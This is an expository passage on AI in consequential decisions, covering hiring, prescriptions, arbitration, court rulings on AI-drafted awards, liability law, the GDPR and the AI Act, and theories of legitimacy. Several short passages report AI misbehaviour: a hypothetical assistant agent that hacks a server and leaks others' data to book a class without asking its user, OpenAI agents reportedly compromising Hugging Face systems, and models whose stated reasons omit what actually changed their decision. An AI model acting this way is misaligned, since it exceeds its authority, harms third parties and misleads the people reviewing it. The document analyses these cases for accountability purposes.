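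The AI therefore only gathered information, while people weighed it and made the choice. Compared with human-led interviews, AI-led ones increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of applicants still employed after 30 days by 17%. Starts and retention rose by almost the same proportion, so the additional hires were about as likely to stay as the others. Judging by the first month, the recruiters found more people who were suitable without lowering their standard.

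Transcripts suggest one reason is that the AI-led interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring, which gave recruiters better material to judge. Among the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI. They may have been motivated more by a convenient interview time than by trust in a machine, and they were choosing who would interview them, not who would decide whether to hire them.

This trial is stronger evidence than Utah's records or the arbitration service, because candidates were randomly assigned to the AI and the employer could see what happened afterwards. But it supports a narrower conclusion, that a model can gather information in a standardised interview better than busy people do. It doesn't show what would have happened if the AI had also picked the candidates. For the clinic, it supports letting a model question the patient at length while the clinician still decides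 on the renewal.

### The Emirati plan for government services

The United Arab Emirates chose a much broader scope in April 2026, when it announced a plan to use AI agents in half of government services. A target of this kind doesn't specify how many steps of each service an agent takes over. Both an agent that fills in a licence application for a resident and one that refuses the licence would count towards it. A government could therefore meet the target mostly with agents that assist people or mostly with agents that decide in their place, and the risks of the two differ greatly.

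A deadline or quota for bringing a certain share of services under agents also gives officials a reason to treat an uncertain result as good enough. Utah's review gate doesn't create this incentive, because officials can leave Doctronic in phase one for as long as the results give them doubts without missing a target.

### Scope, a route to a person, and staged release

The Utah pilots and the AI Arbitrator all began with a narrow class of cases. A fixed drug list and a restriction to construction documents make it easier to tell which cases the system should refuse, and they limit the damage if it fails. But these restrictions tend to change. Doctronic hopes to add injectable medicines once it has shown that the system is safe, though evidence from tablets would do little to show that it is safe for injectables.

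Each system also gives people access to a human. A Doctronic patient can ask for a physician at any point, a pharmacist can refer a renewal back, and the parties to an arbitration have a human arbitrator from the start. Being able to ask for a physician helps a patient most when he knows that something is wrong. The man whose kidneys are failing without symptoms has no reason to ask, so either the system must refer him or a reviewer with access to his test results must catch the problem.

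Staged release suits that kind of hidden risk better, because a physician looks at the patient's case whether or not he asks. Utah sets the amount of review at each stage mainly by how many patients have passed through, but it could also consider what the reviewers can see. A renewal for which the system has a recent kidney result might move to later review fairly soon, while one based only on the patient's answers stays with a physician.

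## Court rulings and statutes on who answers for the decision

Doctronic's system could take part in prescribing only because Utah agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules. Where no such waiver exists, a decision-maker who relies on a model faces three separate legal questions: whether she may delegate the decision, who must pay if it causes a loss, and what the affected person may demand, such as reasons or a fresh decision by a human. A clinician who is allowed to delegate could still owe damages, and a patient could have a right to an explanation of a decision that caused him no loss.

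### An award with invented authorities

*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a Superior Court of Quebec ruling, deals directly with delegation. Centre de Santé Osman houses and cares for adults on behalf of a public health centre in Montreal. It claimed C$1.225 million for August 2019 to July 2022, a period in which it said it had places available but received no payment. The health centre gave its final refusal in November 2021. The agreement that governs such disputes allows 90 days for a written notice of disagreement, but Osman's trade association, ARIHQ, sent its notice in August 2024.

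The agreement required the parties to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten names. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the notice was late. Osman and ARIHQ then asked the court to annul his award.

They argued first that a contract can't shorten the three-year limitation period set by Quebec law. The court rejected this argument because a court reviewing an arbitral award may not correct the arbitrator's errors of law, and Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement, which made the arbitrator's conclusion at least defensible. The court set the award aside because of how he appeared to have reached his decision.

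In his own analysis, the arbitrator relied on one article, three court decisions and one arbitral award. The article was untraceable, and neither the court decisions nor the award existed. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The closest match to the award was a real ruling about a 30-day limit in Quebec's Labour Code, but the arbitrator had cited the award for a 30-day limit in a contract.

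The court inferred on the balance of probabilities that AI had written at least part of the award, because every authority behind the arbitrator's own reasoning was false. No expert had testified to AI use. The court concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome.

### Why the court treated writing reasons as part of deciding

The court applied the rule against sub-delegation, which bars someone given a power to decide from passing it on without permission. *You Couldn't Make it Up*, a legal commentary from Administrative Law Matters, treats the case as a basic example of this rule, since the parties had appointed the arbitrator, not ChatGPT.

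The court gave four grounds for applying the rule to the drafting of an award. The parties choose an arbitrator for his expertise and integrity, so they may expect him to decide. He must keep his deliberations secret. The public must be able to trust arbitration. And writing reasons improves the decision, because people often don't discover that their first impression was wrong until they try to justify it.

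The last ground applies most widely. If a clinician approves a renewal that a model has chosen and explained, she skips the step where she might have noticed a mistake. The court took this point from earlier judgments, not from experiments, although researchers could test it.

Under this rule, an arbitrator may still use research assistants, clerks, translation and help with citations, as long as he remains responsible for the reasons. A statute can also authorise delegation. The ruling does not address cases where the parties themselves agree to let a model draft, as users of the AI Arbitrator do. Because much of the court's reasoning rests on respect for the parties' agreement, that service has a stronger legal basis than an arbitrator's undisclosed use of a model.

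Not every use of AI voids an award. The court looks for a significant breach of the agreed procedure, then weighs the kind of breach, whether it undermined the integrity of the proceedings and how far it affected the award. Minimal use of AI, or an error on a minor point, might not be enough to void the award. In this case the false authorities were central, and a proper check might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. The court did not require proof that he would have changed his mind. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator, who could still reject the claim as late.

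### The arbitrator's reply

Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026), a report on the ruling, drew a comment posted under the name of the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot. He wrote that he had drafted the entire award alone and completed his reasoning before adding any references. He said that someone or something he had turned to for support then suggested authorities, which he added as illustrations. He admitted that he had no formal process for checking them, and said that his duty of reserve had prevented him from telling the court any of this.

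If his account is accurate, a person made the decision and then supported it with bad citations, which is assistance. The court found something much closer to substitution. The award would read the same in both cases. Invented citations are strong evidence that nobody checked them, but weaker evidence of who chose the outcome. An arbitrator who let a model decide and verified every reference would leave no such trace, so a court that works from the text alone will catch careless delegation more often than careful delegation.

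*Administrative Law Matters* suggests that when a decision contains visible signs of AI use, a reviewing court could require the decision-maker to explain how they used the model and to disclose the prompts. Such an order would override the secrecy of deliberation, but it would have allowed the court to test Jeanniot's account.

### A leftover chatbot phrase in Argentina

In June 2025, a judge in the Argentine province of Chubut sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. His written judgment included a line, evidently from a chatbot, that presented a re-edited section as ready to copy and paste. In *PROVINCIA DEL CHUBUT c/ P.R.A* (2025), the appeal court, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, annulled the judgment on its own initiative and ordered a new trial because it could not verify how the judge had arrived at his reasons.

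The province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed that decision in March 2026 in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that a judgment is void only if an irregularity substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. It said that courts should examine the reasons a judge publishes, not the tools he used, and that his deliberation stays secret. The court also insisted that a judge cannot delegate the decision, must exercise real control before issuing it, and answers for the whole text. It sent the case to a new panel to hear the man's original appeal.

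Chubut and Quebec therefore have nearly the same rule against delegation but reached opposite results. One explanation is that the courts had different powers of review. The Quebec court could review only the procedure, not whether the award was right. In Chubut, an appeal court could still examine the evidence and the reasons. The Superior Court of Quebec noted that on an ordinary appeal, a decision without errors might survive a similar breach.

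The two texts also differed in content. Chubut's highest court identified a leftover phrase and broken guidelines, but did not find that the reasoning rested on invented law. Another Argentine court annulled a decision that did rely on false authorities. Marval's *Ruling Annulled due to Unverified Citations Using AI* reports that the unverifiable citations were essential to that decision.

Chubut's approach works well when an appeal court can decide the case again from the evidence, but less well when the outcome depends on discretion, as it does for the length of a sentence. The experiments on loan decisions showed that a model can give acceptable reasons that omit what changed its answer. A court that reads only the reasons would not notice the omission.

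American courts have yet to settle the matter. In LaPaglia v. Valve, a customer in a dispute with a games company asked a federal court to set aside an award because the arbitrator had allegedly used ChatGPT to decide it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reproduces the customer's argument that the agreement gave power to "a neutral arbitrator", so an arbitrator who relied on AI had exceeded his authority. Some of the customer's evidence was poor, since his lawyer's clerk had simply asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI wrote one paragraph and got the answer that the style suggested AI. The court did not rule on whether an arbitrator may delegate a decision to AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, it dismissed the case in December for lack of jurisdiction, partly because the sum in dispute was below $75,000.

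Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* compares guidelines from five arbitration bodies, including the American Arbitration Association, and finds that all five forbid arbitrators to delegate the decision to AI. These guidelines are not law. But under the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing arbitration awards abroad, a court may refuse to enforce an award if the procedure departed from what the parties agreed. If an arbitrator delegated the reasoning to AI, courts in other countries could therefore refuse to enforce the award.

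### The Quebec courts' guidelines for judges

Quebec's judges have had similar trouble. The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) recalls a March newspaper report about a judge's decision that cited non-existent cases. In September, the province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts announced common guidelines in Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), in which the four chief judges said that generative AI cannot do the work of judging, even in part.

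*Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, from the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec, advises judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome or drafting the reasons. A judge may consider using it for secondary tasks, such as compiling a chronology of facts she has already identified, summarizing a document in strictly descriptive terms, or finding a passage in a document she supplies. She must check everything against the source and may not blame the tool for any error.

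This allows a model to help with part of the gathering and almost nothing else. Under the guidelines, a model may assist with descriptive selection, which means reporting what someone said and in what order, but not with normative selection, which means deciding what is relevant or credible. The distinction is clear for a full chronology but harder to apply to a summary. A model that reduces forty pages of testimony to one has to leave most of it out, and it can hardly choose what to omit without judging what matters.

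The confidentiality rules narrow the permitted uses further. Judges should not enter draft judgments, notes on current cases or legally protected information into an AI tool. According to an annex, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside these categories. The courts have no approved, secure tool of their own, so they present the rules as a cautious response that they will review periodically.

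The annex contains an optional checklist, with items on whether the judge formed her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. Such a record would be useful evidence in a dispute like Jeanniot's. But the guidelines are framed as recommendations and set no penalty of their own. They also cover only judges, so they would not have applied to him.

### An airline's chatbot

Whether someone may delegate a decision is a separate question from who pays for a wrong one. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about its discount for bereaved travellers. According to *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* in The Business Times, the chatbot told him he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. This was wrong, and the airline refused to pay.

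Moffatt took Air Canada to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that its chatbot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for its own mistakes. In its 2024 decision, Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal called this argument "remarkable", treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to compensate him.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had failed in its duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The ruling doesn't make companies liable for every mistake their AI makes. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence, and so might one whose customer had good reason to doubt the answer. A small claims decision also doesn't bind other courts, but this one is still a useful guide, because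 accepting Air Canada's argument would have left Moffatt with nobody to sue.

American law starts from a similar position. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide by the law firm Dickinson Wright, notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it and not as a legal agent. The company that supplies the program can be an agent, however. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court in California let a rejected job applicant pursue a claim that a hiring-software vendor had acted as the employers' agent and was liable for discrimination. If the claim succeeds, applicants will be able to sue a vendor with which they have no contract.

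### How a contract moves the loss

Once an injured person wins a claim, a contract between the companies may decide which of them pays. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" when the provider's AI makes a mistake.

Suppose a model wrongly renews a man's prescription, he sues the clinic, and a court awards him $400,000. The clinic pays the vendor $20,000 a year. These figures are invented to illustrate who would bear the loss under three different contracts.

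| Contract between clinic and vendor | Clinic bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic is solely responsible | $400,000 | $0 |
| Vendor is liable up to one year's fees | $380,000 | $20,000 |
| Vendor covers all losses from model errors | $0 | $400,000 |

The man receives the same amount each time, provided the clinic can pay. He did not sign the contract, and The Business Times points out that contracts bind only the people who signed them. He might sue the vendor, but if the clinic has promised to reimburse the vendor for such claims, the clinic still bears the loss. A patient who deals directly with an AI company risks recovering less, because he may have accepted a limit on its liability, such as the damages cap that Utah asked Doctronic to stop applying to renewals.

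Under the first contract, the clinic pays for the model's errors, but only the vendor can retrain the model to fix them. The clinic can review more renewals, buy insurance or stop using the model. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the standard ones. The organisation that answers to the patient may therefore have the least influence over how the model behaves.

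### Harm that nobody instructed

Liability is harder to assign when an agent does something nobody asked for. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority convened lawyers and technologists to examine this problem, and they published a discussion paper in May 2026. A senior official at Singapore's government technology agency gives an example in a Business Times column. A user tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks the server and leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning shows that it would normally have asked her first, but it assumed she was asleep and that the class might fill up.

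To succeed in negligence, a victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the loss. Each element is difficult to prove when a model asked to book a class carries out a cyberattack that leaks people's data. The company that built the model does not know the victims. The defendant needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, but a cyberattack is very different from booking a class. The cause could be the user's instruction, the deploying company's safety rules or the model's training, and a victim would need logs and proprietary code to find out which.

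Singapore's case law gives only partial guidance on who answers for a language model's decision. In Quoine v B2C2, trading software made cryptocurrency deals at about 250 times the market rate, and the court looked at what its programmer had known and intended. It could do so because the software followed fixed instructions. A language model's programmers may have had no intention about the step that caused the harm.

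One alternative is *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. A strictly liable company still has a reason to test its agent, because testing makes harm less likely. If an accident would cost $10 million and $100,000 of testing cuts its probability from 3% to 1%, the expected loss falls by $200,000, so the company gains by testing. The column overlooks this effect when it objects that a company that tests thoroughly would face the same exposure as one that does not, and so would lose its reason to test. The objection has more force if the law makes one company pay for accidents that another could have prevented, which is a real risk when five companies each control part of an agent.

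Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal to assign responsibility according to how dangerous a system is and whether an identifiable person or organisation controls it. A dangerous system with an owner, such as a hospital's system for ranking emergency patients, would face close regulation, and the hospital would be liable. The proposal would keep dangerous systems with no owner away from anything they could damage, and would require agents to carry digital tags that identify their owner and permissions. The tags would help victims trace an agent to someone, but would add little for the clinic's model, whose owner and user are already known.

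### The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Dickinson Wright, the bill would expose both the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when an agent hacks into a computer system. It was still a proposal on 9 November, and the United States had no federal statute on liability for AI agents.

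The bill responds to a gap in computer crime law, which generally punishes people who break into a system intentionally or knowingly. A company may not know that its agent has broken into one. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and attributed this to models using "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

As the firm describes it, the bill deals with hacking rather than bad decisions. An agent that wrongly refuses a prescription or undervalues a builder's claim has not hacked anything, so anyone harmed by the decision would still depend on the law of negligence, product liability, discrimination or professional malpractice.

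### Article 22 and the meaning of "decision"

Someone whom a model has refused may want a different decision rather than damages. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give his point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data, so a European clinic would normally need the man's explicit consent, or a specific law, before a model could decide his renewal alone.

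Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could avoid it by adding a token human approval, if that were enough to take a decision outside the article. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a version of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a computed score of her creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

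The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman would have been left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not have been the decision-maker.

The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another. Its reasoning might also apply when the same organisation uses the model and employs the reviewer, as when a clinician approves 300 drafts at 24 seconds each, but the court did not decide that. Somebody would also have to show how strongly the reviewer relied on the model, and a high approval rate can't prove this.

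In February 2025, the same court clarified what explanation a person can demand. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the system had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Researchers use much the same test to check whether a model's stated reasons are faithful. The man at the clinic could learn, for example, that a more recent blood test would have led to a renewal.

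### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but later replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions on most of the legal grounds for processing personal data, as long as they provide safeguards.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
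|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with significant effects | No meaningful human involvement, with significant effects |
| Starting point | Forbidden, with three exceptions | Allowed on most legal grounds |
| Health and other sensitive data | Stricter conditions | Stricter conditions remain |
| What the person can demand | An explanation, human intervention, a chance to object | Information, human intervention, a chance to object |

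A British lender or employer can therefore automate a refusal without first obtaining consent or showing that automation is necessary. This matters much less for prescriptions, because the stricter conditions for health data remain. The change also moves protection from before the decision to after it, so the person has to learn that a machine decided, judge that the decision was wrong and object. Unlike a refused applicant, a patient whose prescription is wrongly renewed has no reason to do this.

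The EU may move partly in the same direction. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to let a company use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

### Article 14 and the duty to oversee

The GDPR gives rights to the person affected, whereas the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on those who build and use AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

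High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. They also include helping judges or arbitrators research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. A tool that drafted an award like the one in the ARIHQ case could therefore fall under Article 14 in Europe.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An organisation should check the current text of the Act before relying on the original timetable.

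Article 14 covers the design of oversight and the overseer's authority, but sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. An organisation could appoint a trained clinician, give her a stop button and warn her about automation bias, and she might still miss most of the model's mistakes, as reviewers in experiments often have. The regulator could learn from the organisation's records who was responsible and what she had the power to do. To find out whether her review protected patients, the regulator would need to see how she handled cases in which the model was wrong.

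## Legitimacy in argument and in public opinion

Utah's officials had the legal power to let an AI system help renew prescriptions, but most members of the state's Medical Licensing Board asked them to suspend the programme. Good safety data could resolve much of the board's complaint. The objection that some decisions must come from a person would remain even if the system never made a mistake. Philosophers and lawyers developed many of the arguments on this question with risk scores and similar systems in mind, and some of them change when a system can read and write.

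### The case for a human author

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, gives a short version of the case. "Algocracy" is his word for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. He argues that a legitimate public procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both and so threatens legitimacy. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, adds conditions about who holds power and who can take it away. Neither of them argues for a human author in exactly these terms, but their ideas support a fuller argument:

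1. Anyone with power over other people needs a right to decide, and deciding well does not supply that right.
2. The people affected have a claim to reasons from someone who can answer for them.
3. They have a claim to an equal chance to be heard.
4. They or their representatives must be able to remove the decision-maker.
5. A model cannot answer for its reasons, give anyone a hearing or lose office in the way these claims require.
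6. Therefore, a person must make the decision.

Lazar defends the first premise by separating what someone uses power for, how they use it and who they are. A decision-maker with good aims and fair procedures can still lack the right to decide, as the well-read neighbour would if she renewed the man's prescription. For Lazar, the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation. He applies the strictest standards where the stakes are high and someone uses power to govern, that is, to set and enforce the rules by which an institution works. A benefits agency governs in this sense, and so does a social media company that decides which posts to remove. A clinic that renews one man's tablets hardly does, so the argument has less force there.

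Someone who judges procedures only by their results will reject the first premise and give the decision to whoever makes it best. Danaher objects that such a person might have to defend cruel treatment of a witness if it produced more accurate evidence. He finds it just as odd to care only about procedure, since a respectful process can produce clearly bad results. He therefore counts both procedure and results, so a large gain in accuracy could outweigh some loss of participation.

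### Reasons from someone who can answer

Lazar supports the second premise with a story about litter. A town uses a secret computer system to pick 100 residents at random as special constables, and keeps no record of who was picked. One of them orders you to pick up rubbish you did not drop. You cannot find out whether he is a real constable, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority over you. People who authorise someone to use power must be able to check that he uses it properly, and they can do this only if he can explain his decisions.

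Lazar thinks officials owe this explanation mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person whose case it is. They need not explain every decision, as long as they could do so on request in terms a reasonably competent citizen would understand. As *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises his view, the explanation must cover the system's rules and show that the training data were suitable evidence, the process is robust, and the system can make the right decisions for the right reasons.

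An agency might meet this standard without having a person make each decision, but it would have to publish its instructions to the model, its tests and its error rates, and let outsiders check them. Lazar's argument therefore supports having people answer for the whole system more strongly than having a person decide each case. In *Political authority and expertise*, Peter discusses another view, that only someone with the standing to hold other people accountable can give them binding reasons to act. A model may lack that standing, but the head of the agency that uses it could have it.

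The usual reply to the second premise is that human officials often give poor reasons or none. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that the US Supreme Court turns down appeals and trial judges reject objections without explanation. He argues that a government that had to give full reasons for everything could not function. He adds that an automated decision has human reasons behind it, because designers chose the training data, the relevant factors and the goal.

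These replies are weaker when a language model refuses someone a benefit. Several of Huq's examples are procedural rulings, and people who tolerate an unexplained ruling on evidence may not tolerate an unexplained refusal of rent money. He was also writing about classifiers that engineers build for a particular decision. The engineers who train a general-purpose language model usually have no particular benefit in mind, so most of the human reasons for a refusal would have to come from the agency's own instructions.

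People also disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Danaher argues that taxpayers must be able to examine the factors a system uses to pick out likely tax evaders, though not every line of its code. He compares taxpayers who know only the system's purpose to workers in an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the algorithm. Danaher thinks the same dependence would be much more serious in a court or a tax office.

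*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them, for example when someone can't challenge a refusal because they can't find out what caused it. If so, an effective appeal would remove part of the objection even if nobody fully understood the model. The paper also argues that algorithms do not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense, so standards designed for human rulers may not apply to them. But the officials who deploy a model still have these duties.

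### An equal chance to be heard

Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into the result. This seems a strong argument for a right to human review.

Huq replies that such a right would also help people whom the system had correctly refused, whom he calls the "Elizabeth Taylors". A reviewer can't easily tell them from the Catherines, and wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Twenty of those 50 appeal, as do 180 of the people refused correctly. If a reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong refusals that reach her and 10% of the correct ones, she fixes 16 errors and makes 18 new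 ones.

Total errors rise from 50 to 52, but the review may still be worth having. If leaving a family without a home is twice as bad as giving help to someone who does not qualify, the reviewer prevents 32 units of harm and causes 18. Huq recognises that an undeserved benefit may take money from someone who needs it, so wrongly giving help could also be the worse error. The effect of a right to appeal depends on the relative harm of the two errors as well as on the reviewer's accuracy.

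He also has evidence from real overrides. In two studies, probation officers who departed from a statistical risk assessment made the predictions less accurate. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom in 2005 to depart from sentencing guidelines, differences between judges grew sharply and in some places nearly doubled. This variation matters for the third premise because an equal chance to be heard is worth less if the result depends on which judge hears the case. Lazar includes treating like cases alike among the conditions of legitimate power, so people have a claim to consistency as well as to a hearing.

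People also have a claim to a timely answer. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), Nevada planned to use a model to draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits, which would cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Someone without an income may prefer a quick ruling by a model to a better hearing several weeks later, especially if they can appeal to a person.

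Language models weaken one part of the case for human review. The system that flagged Taylor could not process her explanation. A language model could read her letter, compare the records and find that they belonged to someone else. If being heard means only that the decision takes account of what she wrote, a language model can meet that requirement without a human.

An applicant may still want a person to listen to her. Huq suspects this wish may be little more than an aesthetic preference. He points out that a rushed official who disapproves of an applicant can humiliate her in a way an impersonal machine does not. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the broader argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that it ignores the special emotional and moral considerations involved in judging people.

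Huq concludes that people should have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. He would rather spend money on testing and repairing the system than on reviewing individual cases. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want an individual right to challenge an AI decision in addition to regulation of the whole system. They and Huq disagree partly about what counts as a wrong. Huq mainly asks whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, since any system makes some mistakes. But a low error rate doesn't help Taylor, who still has no housing assistance. Appeals also reveal mistakes that an audit might miss, so the two remedies can support each other.

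### A decision-maker people can remove

Lazar thinks the power to remove officials restores some equality between them and the people they govern. Officials have power over us in a particular decision, but we can replace them if they use it badly. In one way a model is easier to remove than an official, because an agency can switch it off without a disciplinary hearing. But the people affected can get it switched off only if they know that a model is deciding and can put pressure on whoever controls the contract.

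Software can also shift power to people nobody elected. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a risk score that informs pretrial detention decisions in several parts of the United States. The chief executive of the company that makes it could change many of these decisions by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. A county's voters can't remove that executive, as they can their own judge.

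Consent is sometimes an alternative to removal. Both sides in a construction dispute can agree to use the AI Arbitrator, and explicit consent is one of the exceptions to the European Union's ban on solely automated decisions. Lazar doubts that uninformed consent has much moral force, and he thinks people must be able to withdraw their consent. A man who has no doctor and can renew his tablets only through an app has little choice about consenting. In taxation and criminal justice, authorities do not ask for the individual's consent.

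Together, the replies cast more doubt on whether the conclusion follows than on the premises. People affected by a decision have good claims to reasons, a hearing and control over whoever has power. A government can often satisfy these claims by making named officials answer for the model's decisions and letting people appeal to someone who can reverse them. The argument for requiring a human author for every decision is strongest when the state uses force, the affected person can't go elsewhere and the decision depends on disputed values.

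### The comparison with administrative agencies

Legislatures already delegate decisions to agencies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares this with delegating decisions to AI. An environmental agency knows more about pollution than the legislators who created it or the judges who review its work, and it may drift from the purpose the legislators gave it. American administrative law has developed ways to control such agencies without doing their work for them. Caputo applies these methods mainly to decisions about governing AI, such as how risky a system must be before its developer has to test it fully, but they also suit a model that decides ordinary cases.

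| Rule for US agencies | Possible rule for a benefits model | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow | Pay anyone who meets the listed conditions, and refer doubtful cases | A new version of the model may read the same instruction differently |
| Congress must be very explicit when it delegates questions of major importance | People set the size of the benefit and decide accusations of fraud | Staff may come to treat the model's view on these matters as final |
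| The agency must consider the evidence and put its true reasons on record | Keep the evidence, the model's answer and its reasons | The stated reasons may not be the actual ones |
| The public can comment on proposed rules | Publish the model's instructions and answer objections | Training may influence decisions in ways the instructions do not show |

The second rule reserves some matters for people, regardless of how accurate a model is. A quota does not specify which matters to reserve, so the Emirati plan to use agents in half of government services could be met by delegating either trivial decisions or grave ones.

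The third rule lets judges supervise experts whose work they can't fully assess. A court may be unable to decide how much of a chemical is safe, but it can check whether the agency considered the evidence. It can also reject a justification that the agency invented afterwards. Caputo suggests that researchers could eventually offer a better guarantee for AI than courts have for human agencies, by studying a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning.

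In the experiments on loan applications, the model seldom mentioned an applicant's religion when religion had changed its decision. A file of its stated reasons could therefore look complete but omit the factor that mattered. An agency should also keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and the documents it read, so that a court could have the case run again with one fact changed. Rerunning the case depends on the vendor keeping old versions available.

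The comparison between an agency and a model is weakest when things go wrong. A court can order an agency to pay or to reconsider, and a legislature can change its leaders, cut its budget or abolish it. A caseworker who thinks a policy is cruel can object, resign or talk to a journalist. A model has no money or job to lose, and a thousand copies of it will probably miss the same problems. Switching the model off is simple only while the agency still employs people who can do the work.

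It therefore makes more sense to treat the agency as the delegate and the model as its tool, since there is then someone who can be sued or dismissed. This also raises the question of whether a body that received power from others may pass any of it on. The Quebec court faced that question in the case of the arbitrator's award. A legislature could settle the question by stating which decisions an agency may automate.

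Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and the law he draws on is changing. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law it administers. If American judges are unwilling to let human experts decide the limits of their own powers, they have little reason to give a model more freedom.

### The responsibility gap and the powerless reviewer

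When a model takes part in a decision, it can be hard to find anyone who deserves the blame for a mistake. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2004 paper by Matthias and illustrates it with a bank that wrongly rejects loan applicants from a protected group. The loan officer followed the procedure, the vendor's model only made recommendations, and the compliance department can't find a single act that caused the harm. Blame can also be hard to assign when there are too many candidates, each with a partial excuse.

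Strict liability would compensate the applicants, but it wouldn't settle whether anyone acted wrongly. Anyone who thinks a person must answer for a decision morally as well as financially therefore has a reason to keep a human as the decision-maker.

Adding a human signature can create the opposite problem, in which a reviewer with little power takes the blame. Under Nevada's plan, a human referee would read the model's draft and sign it if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. AUSPUBLAW's account mentions no investigation when she agrees, so signing would usually be the easier choice. Her name would be on any ruling that turned out to be wrong, even though she might have had only five minutes to read the file.

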